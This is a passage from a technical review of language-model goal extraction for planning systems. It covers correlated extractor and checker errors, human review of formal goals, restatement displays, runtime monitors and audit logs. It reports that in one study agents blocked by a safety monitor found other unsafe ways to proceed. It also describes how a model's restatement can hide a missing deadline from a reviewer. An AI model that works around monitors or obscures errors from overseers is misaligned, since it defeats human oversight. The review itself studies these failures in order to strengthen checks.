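4. The software adds up the similarity scores for each combination and ranks the plans by the total. An expert can then choose from the ranked list.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, so a correct definition passes with a probability the developer chooses. That probability doesn't indicate how many wrong definitions also pass.

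An untrained encoder might give a definition with one missing condition almost the same score as the complete one. Huang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on definitions in which they had deliberately removed, added, negated or moved a condition. They report that their pipeline planned better than a language model alone, but this doesn't show how often the top-ranked interpretation is the one a user meant.

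Using the planner step to filter goals would be risky. If the direct flight and the Elm route are both closed, no plan gets the pallets to Cedar by 18:00. The filter would discard the goal that includes the deadline and keep one that omits it. The coordinator would then receive a plan to deliver the pallets at 21:00, when they should have been told that the request was impossible.

### When agreement counts as evidence

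All these methods treat agreement between the extractor and the checker as evidence that a goal is faithful. Both interpret the request, and if their errors have unrelated causes, they will seldom make the same mistake, so a goal that satisfies both is probably right.

Suppose an extractor gets 5% of goals wrong and tests have shown that a checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker does equally well on this extractor's errors, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of goals are wrong and pass the check. Now suppose that half the extractor's errors are misreadings that the checker shares and never catches:

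```
shared misreadings:  0.025 × 1.0 = 0.025
other errors:        0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005
total                              0.030
```

Three times as many faulty goals get through, 3% instead of 1%. Adding a second checker of the same kind should cut the 1% rate to 0.2%, but it would cut the 3% rate only to 2.6%. No number of such checkers could bring the higher rate below 2.5%.

The checker caught 40% of this extractor's errors, not the estimated 80%, because the developer tested it on randomly planted errors, which include few of the misreadings that language models share. If the developer had tested it on the extractor's own errors, those misreadings would have counted as misses and the estimate would have been right. So a single check doesn't need to be independent of the extractor, as long as developers measure it on the errors it will be used to catch.

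Independence also matters when a system combines checks. Opt-Verifier's structure check misses 33% of constraint errors, and its solution check misses 21%. Only 7% of those errors get past both checks if the misses are unrelated, but 21% do if the solution check misses only errors that the structure check also misses.

The errors may well be related. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and critic in their main tests, VeriSimpl also uses one model for both jobs, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for every agent. Using different models may not be enough, because an unclear request can mislead all of them. In experiments by Wang, Song and colleagues, three models from different companies all failed on the same coin puzzle.

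Abdul Rahman and colleagues describe two faulty programs that passed because the program and the checker shared a misreading. One, for a pet food company, maximised profit but left out the cost of grain and meat. When the software hid the profit figure, the language model at first included those costs, and the mismatch exposed the error. In another run, the model left out the same costs, so the figures matched and the program passed.

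The other example is less convincing because the supposedly faulty program may have been correct. Bus drivers work eight-hour shifts that each cover two four-hour periods, and the day's six periods need 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 drivers. According to the researchers, the program and the checker both treated each variable as the number of drivers present in a period, when it should have been the number starting then. A program that staffed each period separately would give 290 drivers, but they report that this one gave 150, which is the right answer. No driver can cover more than one of the second, fourth and sixth periods, which need 150 between them, and 150 drivers are enough for the whole day.

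The VeriSimpl results can be used to estimate roughly how common shared misreadings are. Full verification passed 31% of the correct programs and 8% of the wrong ones. Many correct programs failed only because the language model answered one of the questions incorrectly. If such errors cause programs with a shared misreading to fail as often as correct ones, about a quarter of the wrong programs had a shared misreading. At that rate, 2% of faulty goals would pass in the invented example, twice the figure from the simple calculation. The estimate is based on only nine programs, some of which may have been marked wrong only because the reference was faulty.

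### Making checks more independent

Developers could use a different language model as the checker. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check and revise mathematical formulations written by ORLM, a smaller model trained for optimisation. Accuracy rose from 85% to 92% on NL4Opt and from 38% to 42% on IndustryOR. But GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the faulty formulations, and Liu and colleagues didn't test ORLM checking its own work, so we can't tell whether using a different model as the checker caused the gain.

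Another remedy is to hide the specification from the checker so that it can't follow the extractor's reasoning. VeriSimpl hides the program but passes on its list of variables, so a mistake about what a variable means can still reach the checker. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suggest also checking the variables' definitions and looking for requirements missing from the program, but neither extension has results yet.

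Asking the same model more questions seems to add little. On NL4Opt, the largest of the four benchmarks, the programs that passed were right 92.6% of the time when only the constraint questions were used, and 92.7% of the time when every check was used. The extra checks rejected many more programs, but apparently rejected right and wrong ones in similar proportions. On the three smaller benchmarks, combining the checks improved reliability, though only 29 programs there passed the combined check.

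Selecting the best of ten candidates could make the check less independent, because it creates more chances for a faulty program to be paired with a checker that makes the same mistake, as in the pet food case. It would be safer to repeat the questions for the selected candidate and consult the user about any disagreement, though this would cause more false alarms.

Checking a goal against different evidence may help more than checking it with a different model. Opt-Verifier's solution check, which looks at the consequences of a model, caught 79% of constraint errors, while the structure check caught 67%. A planning system could also compare the plan with records the extractor never used, such as the storage temperature of each medicine or the closing time of each airfield.

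Ordinary software can also check the critical fields. A short program could find every time, quantity and place name in the request and report any that have no counterpart in the goal. It would always catch a missing "18:00", regardless of how the language models interpreted the request, but it would miss a deadline such as "before the storm". None of the systems described above includes such a check, although it would be easy to build.

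None of these results shows how much independence any remedy provides. To measure that, researchers would have to collect one extractor's errors and count how many of them the checkers miss, individually and in combination. The 6,292 expert-labelled models behind *OptArgus* would suit this test because they contain errors from 13 language models. A company running the test on its own requests, with an extractor that is wrong 5% of the time, would have to label about 2,000 requests to collect 100 errors.

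## Human review and monitoring during execution

Automatic checks let some wrong goals through, so many designs add a person who approves the goal before the plan starts. The argument for this step has four premises:

1. The coordinator sees the goal that the planner will receive.
2. The coordinator understands it.
3. The coordinator notices if something is wrong or missing.
4. The coordinator has the time and authority to stop the plan.

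If all four premises are true, no wrong goal gets past the coordinator. But small weaknesses add up. If each premise holds for 90% of the wrong goals for which the earlier premises held, the coordinator stops 0.9⁴ = 66% of wrong goals and approves about a third. Experiments suggest that the rate is below 90% for understanding a goal and noticing its faults.

### Reading a formal goal

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants read rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid, where blue had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. For each of 30 specifications, they decided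 whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules.

A goal such as "Deliver the pallets to Cedar at lowest cost" is safe only if every plan that satisfies it would be acceptable, and a coordinator reviewing the goal has to judge whether that is true.

On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Most of the participants' judgments were correct for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A coordinator who approves the pallet goal after picturing only the direct flight would make the same mistake.

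Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole difficulty. Working out everything a set of rules permits is hard in any notation. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

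The participants were new to the game, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that people checking real robots would score the same. Still, hardly anyone had tested the question before. None of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to people had checked this with human readers.

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment by having them work through examples. Some participants steered an agent around a grid to find out what a specification allowed, with or without feedback on whether their routes complied. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who explored with feedback, people who explored without it and people who didn't explore. The game and the questions differed from those in the earlier study, so the rise from 45% doesn't show that people had become better at the task.

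### Restating the goal in plain words

Most systems would instead ask the coordinator whether a sentence matches what they meant, which is easier to answer. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes one such system. A language model translates a requirement into an STL formula, and a separate step turns the formula back into English. The user then accepts the restatement or types a correction, for up to ten rounds.

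In one example, a projector room's blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The restatement read that the blind would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", which exposed the mistake. After a correction, the model fixed the formula by replacing the operator for "eventually" with the one for "always".

Ye and Yin tested the system with real users in 280 sessions, covering 40 requirements with each of seven language models. Users accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72.1%). Most of the failures came from the three smallest models. With the four stronger models, users accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions and typed 102 corrections in total. These results show that people without training in logic can use such a system, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many of the accepted formulas were right.

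Better evidence about correctness comes from a version in which three language models took the user's place and compared each restatement with the requirement. Experts examined 634 formulas that this panel had accepted and found 629 correct, so a restatement can contain enough information for a careful reader to judge a formula. But where a requirement was incomplete, the panel received a version completed by an expert, which included the missing information. A coordinator who has forgotten about refrigeration has no such version to compare with the restatement.

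Ye and Yin also simulated a careless reviewer by making the automatic judge accept 10% of faulty formulas. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, 92% of runs then ended in acceptance, but the share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 62.5%. The drop exceeds 10% because a model that keeps making mistakes gives the reviewer many chances to let one through. A reviewer who misses one faulty version in ten has a 65% chance of accepting at least one when shown ten faulty versions in a row (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

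### How a restatement can hide the error

If the language model that wrote the goal also writes the restatement, it may still have the request in its context. It could then take the deadline from the request and write "Deliver 12 pallets to Cedar before the storm, at lowest cost," even though the goal has no deadline. The coordinator would approve a sentence that the planner never receives, without having seen the actual goal.

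Ye and Yin avoid this by giving the restating step only the formula. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a method for deciding which translations into temporal logic to trust, uses a similar step. Its prompt requires the model to give the exact numbers for every time interval and forbids adding or dropping conditions.

Hiding the request doesn't remove every shared mistake. Suppose the domain model contains a predicate `(delivered p)` that becomes true when a load reaches any depot in the region. A language model that misreads it as "arrived at its destination" will use it in the goal and then restate the goal as "the pallets have been delivered", so the coordinator will see nothing wrong. Fixed phrases for each predicate, written once by whoever built the domain model, would prevent this, though some of the English would be clumsy.

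Restating a formula in English can also bring back an ambiguity that the formula had removed. In a test on 400 cases, Ye and Yin's panel wrongly accepted one formula because the restatement didn't make clear how "and" and "or" were grouped. Similarly, "by air or by road and refrigerated" leaves a reader unsure whether air shipments must be refrigerated too.

STL makes omissions slightly easier to spot than a basic PDDL goal does. STL's "eventually" operator always has a time interval, so if the model drops the deadline, the interval runs to infinity and an exact restatement will include "no time limit". A basic PDDL goal has no such interval. A designer can get the same effect with a form that lists every critical field, including the empty ones, so the coordinator reads "Deadline: none".

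*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a requirement each part of the formula expresses. In the pallet example, the explanation should show that no part of the formula expresses "before the storm". But because the model writes the explanation, it could include a match that doesn't exist. The paper also discusses ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline. Because the program works from the formula, the timeline can't include a deadline that the formula lacks.

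### What to show the coordinator

The table shows what each kind of display would contain if the language model had dropped the 18:00 deadline. The planner would then choose the Birch route instead of the Elm route.

| Display | What the coordinator sees | Whether it exposes the missing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Formal goal | A PDDL line placing the pallets at Cedar and another minimising cost | Only to someone who reads PDDL and looks for a line that isn't there |
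| Restatement by a model that can see the request | "12 pallets to Cedar before the storm, at lowest cost" | No, it hides the error |
| Restatement from the goal alone | "12 pallets to Cedar, at lowest cost" | Yes, if the coordinator notices an omission |
| Form with fixed fields | "Destination: Cedar. Deadline: none." | Yes, in words |
| Plan | "Via Birch, arrives 21:00, costs 15,000" | Yes, if the coordinator remembers when Cedar closes |
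| Contrast between two plans | "Via Birch, arrives 21:00, costs 15,000. If they must arrive by 18:00: via Elm, arrives 17:00, costs 30,000" | Yes, with the price of adding the deadline |

Reviewing the plan can reveal a missing deadline. An optimal planner that wasn't given the deadline chooses a late route only when it is cheaper, and the late arrival then appears in the plan. If the cheapest route arrives in time anyway, the omission does no harm that day. But reviewers can see only what the display includes. The line about the Birch route doesn't mention temperature, so it wouldn't reveal that the medicines were in an ordinary lorry. Reviewers can also easily overlook one late arrival in a plan with 200 deliveries.

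A contrast draws attention to the decision that matters, but the software needs a second interpretation of the request to compare with. To create one without guessing what the coordinator meant, it can take each critical field left empty, add a plausible condition, such as arrival before the airfield closes, and run the planner again. The coordinator only needs to see the result if the plan changes, and can then choose between the two versions. For a large optimisation problem, the extra runs could take too long.

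Siu and colleagues similarly suggest that people choose between several specifications, which would counter the habit of approving whatever is on the screen, and that designers show example plans beside each one. They didn't test either idea in their experiment. The comparison in the table is also untested, since it comes from reasoning about one case rather than from observing coordinators.

### Asking about the plan

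A coordinator who doubts a plan could also ask the system about it. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a framework for this. A language model works out what kind of question the user is asking and which goals it concerns. A separate program calculates which goals conflict, and another copy of the language model explains the result. For example, if a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner on the evening of the children's match, the system answers that the parent would have to drop the match from the plan.

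The researchers tested the framework by having 131 people plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, each with a point value, and 224 minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be achieved together, though dropping any one makes the rest achievable. Participants had 15 minutes to find a combination worth as many points as possible. One group of 66 could type questions or pick from suggestions, and the other 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received template answers.

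People who used the language model averaged 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the other group, and the difference wasn't significant. But the language-model group rated their interface as significantly more helpful than the other group rated theirs. As in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants' impressions didn't reliably reflect their results. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher, though they may have just been more diligent.

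The study provides little evidence about how well people catch wrong goals. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the component that translates new goals so that everyone would have the same task, which meant participants never had to discover that a goal was missing. A pilot study suggests they would have found this difficult. Lay users struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions, which accounted for 61.7% of the questions the language-model group asked in the main study.

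A coordinator who doesn't know that the deadline is missing has no reason to ask about it. The system would have to suggest a question such as "Can the pallets arrive before Cedar closes?" It would then have to translate that question correctly, and the language model could repeat its mistake. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the participants' questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly.

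### Time and authority to stop the plan

Noticing a fault helps only if the coordinator can still act on it. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) argue that robots should verify a mission and give the human feedback before planning begins, whereas many existing methods check during or after planning. An early check makes sense for the pallets, which may be impossible to redirect in time once they have left.

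Other designs let people intervene later. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) describes a system for underwater vehicles in which the operator can approve or edit the language model's commands in real time. But the fault may be hard to see in individual commands. Each instruction for driving to Birch looks sensible by itself, even though the goal is wrong.

The workload also has to leave operators time for checking. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system in which a language model commands a swarm of drones and a person supervises. Operators rated their workload at 28.3% on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. A low rating is good if operators still catch wrong goals, but an operator who approves everything without reading it would also report a low workload.

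An approval screen needs to let reviewers correct the goal as well as reject it. In one of Ye and Yin's examples, a robot had to stay in a room, collect food, deliver it within two minutes and keep below a speed limit. The small language model translating these requirements into a formula kept only the first. A simulated user explained what was missing after every attempt, but the model returned the same formula from the fourth round to the tenth. With a storm approaching, a coordinator would need a field for entering "18:00" directly into the specification.

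Some organisations also want a second person to check the plan. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich took this approach in a pipeline for mobile robots whose operators have little or no training in formal planning. A language model extracts goals and constraints from a written mission instruction and stores them in a planner-independent form, which other software converts for the planner in use. The researchers want plan validation to be simple and to follow the four-eyes principle, which normally requires two people to agree.

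On mission instructions written by operators, the extractor identified more goals exactly and covered more constraints than a strong rule-based program. The researchers also built the pipeline into AUSPEX, an open-source decision-making framework for rescue drones (Döschl, Sommer and Kiam, 2025), and demonstrated it on a search-and-rescue scenario. The comparison and the demonstration tested the software, but not the second person's ability to find mistakes.

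A second reader knows different things. The coordinator knows what they want but may wrongly believe that every lorry is refrigerated. A colleague in the transport office may know that some aren't, and would probably question a plan to send medicines in an unrefrigerated one. But the colleague can't know about a deadline that the coordinator never wrote down. To catch a translation error, the second reader needs to see the original request beside the goal, and to compare the two before learning that the coordinator has approved the goal.

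### Turning constraints into monitors

Once the plan starts, a program called a *runtime monitor* can check whether the constraints in the specification are being met and react when one fails, for example by alerting someone, blocking an action or requesting a new plan from the planner.

Suppose the system has extracted the 18:00 deadline correctly and the pallets are travelling through Elm. If the monitor checked only at 18:00 whether they had arrived, its warning would come too late. It should instead check the forecast arrival throughout the journey. STL is useful for this because it can also measure how far a condition is from being broken, a quantity called robustness. Here it is the time between the forecast arrival and the deadline:

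```
time     forecast arrival    margin
13:00         17:00          +60 min
14:00         17:40          +20 min
14:30         18:20          -20 min   → alert and replan
```

The software could warn the coordinator at 14:00, when the margin has shrunk to 20 minutes, and request another route from the planner at 14:30. A second monitor could check that the temperature in the lorry stays between 2 and 8 °C.

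*PEACE* (2026) applies the same idea to drones. A language model writes the mission plan, and a separate service checks it against safety constraints before the flight. During the flight, the service also checks every movement command. If the drone can't carry out a step, the language model can try a limited number of times to write a new plan. The model isn't involved in the drone's fast control, so a slow or invented answer can't steer the drone directly.

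A monitor of this kind enforces the specification, so it can't detect a constraint that the language model never extracted. If the extracted goal leaves out the deadline, the monitor won't check the arrival time. The pallets travel through Birch, every check passes, and the screen shows a normal delivery while the lorry heads for a closed town. This could be worse than having no monitor, because a coordinator who sees every check pass has less reason to look at the arrival time.

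Monitors can catch some of these errors if they also enforce rules from company records, such as each airfield's closing time. A monitor would then reject the Birch plan before departure, whatever the language model had extracted. But such rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and they don't include this particular coordinator's need for the pallets by noon.

### How well monitoring has worked

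Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce such rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan, so a journey can run late even if each leg obeys every rule.

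Blocking a bad action doesn't get the job done either. Dantas and colleagues recommend a measure called the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without a breach / all tasks

A monitor that stops the lorry to Birch prevents a late delivery, but the task still fails if nobody finds another way to get the medicines to the patients. In a study on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The review calls this loss the *verifier tax*.

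The tax may be smaller when a planner chooses the actions. If a monitor rejects the Birch route, the software can add the broken rule to the specification, and a complete planner will then find a route that satisfies the specification if one exists. The τ-Bench agents had no such guarantee. The prediction of a smaller tax is based on how planners work, and the τ-Bench result neither supports nor contradicts it.

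Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings because each depends on one or two studies in narrow areas. They name specification as the bottleneck. The scores they cite for translation into PDDL, 24.8% to 34.2%, are far below what newer models achieve on Planetarium, but a monitor still can't be better than the constraints it is given.

The enforcement results that the review puts first come from household and customer-service agents. They might not hold for freight, where plans run for hours or days, position reports arrive late or not at all, and a step can't be undone once a lorry is on the road.

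### What the log should contain

Rousek, of the University of Defence in Brno, proposes building language-model systems for military decisions around an audit trail. His framework divides the work into explicit tasks, records where each piece of evidence came from, and requires authorisation before certain steps. The proposal is conceptual, but it translates easily to logistics. For each request, the log should contain:

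- the request in the user's own words, and the versions of the language model and domain model
- the extracted goal and the system's confidence in it
- any questions the system asked, with the answers
- the exact text or plan that the reviewer saw, their decision and how long it took
- the plan, the monitor's alerts and any change of route
- later corrections, with the reason for each

The log should include what the reviewer saw on screen, because a restatement of the goal can differ from the goal itself. Without that record, an investigator couldn't tell whether the coordinator overlooked "Deadline: none" or approved a restatement that mentioned the storm.

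With these records, an operator can track several rates:

| Rate | Calculation | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Changes at review | Goals changed by reviewers / goals reviewed | A fall may mean better extraction or less careful reading |
| Useful questions | Questions whose answer changed the goal / questions asked | A low rate means that the system is wasting people's time |
| Late corrections | Plans corrected after approval / plans approved | A rise means that review is missing more, or that needs are changing more often |
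| Useful alerts | Alerts that led to a change / all alerts | A low rate teaches people to ignore the monitor |
| Calibration | Correct goals / goals given about the same confidence | A gap from the stated confidence means that the acceptance threshold is in the wrong place |

Calculating the calibration rate requires a reliable label for each goal, and late corrections can't provide this because they include only the errors that somebody found. Suppose a company approves 1,000 goals and later corrects 20 of them, or 2%. An expert then examines a random 200 of the 1,000, asks each coordinator what they had wanted, and finds 10 wrong goals. This gives an estimated error rate of 5%, or about 50 wrong goals. By that estimate, more than half were never found. With this sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%. The expert has to speak to the coordinators soon after the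 event, while they still remember the conditions they didn't state.

A company can also measure its reviewers directly by slipping deliberately faulty goals into the queue and counting how many they catch, provided that software stops those goals from reaching the planner. As in tests of automatic checkers, the planted faults should be copies of real errors, such as dropped deadlines from the log. None of the experiments described here has tested freight dispatchers this way, so it is unknown what share of missing deadlines they would catch with any of the displays in the table. It is also unknown what share would be caught by monitors that enforce constraints extracted from a dispatcher's request.
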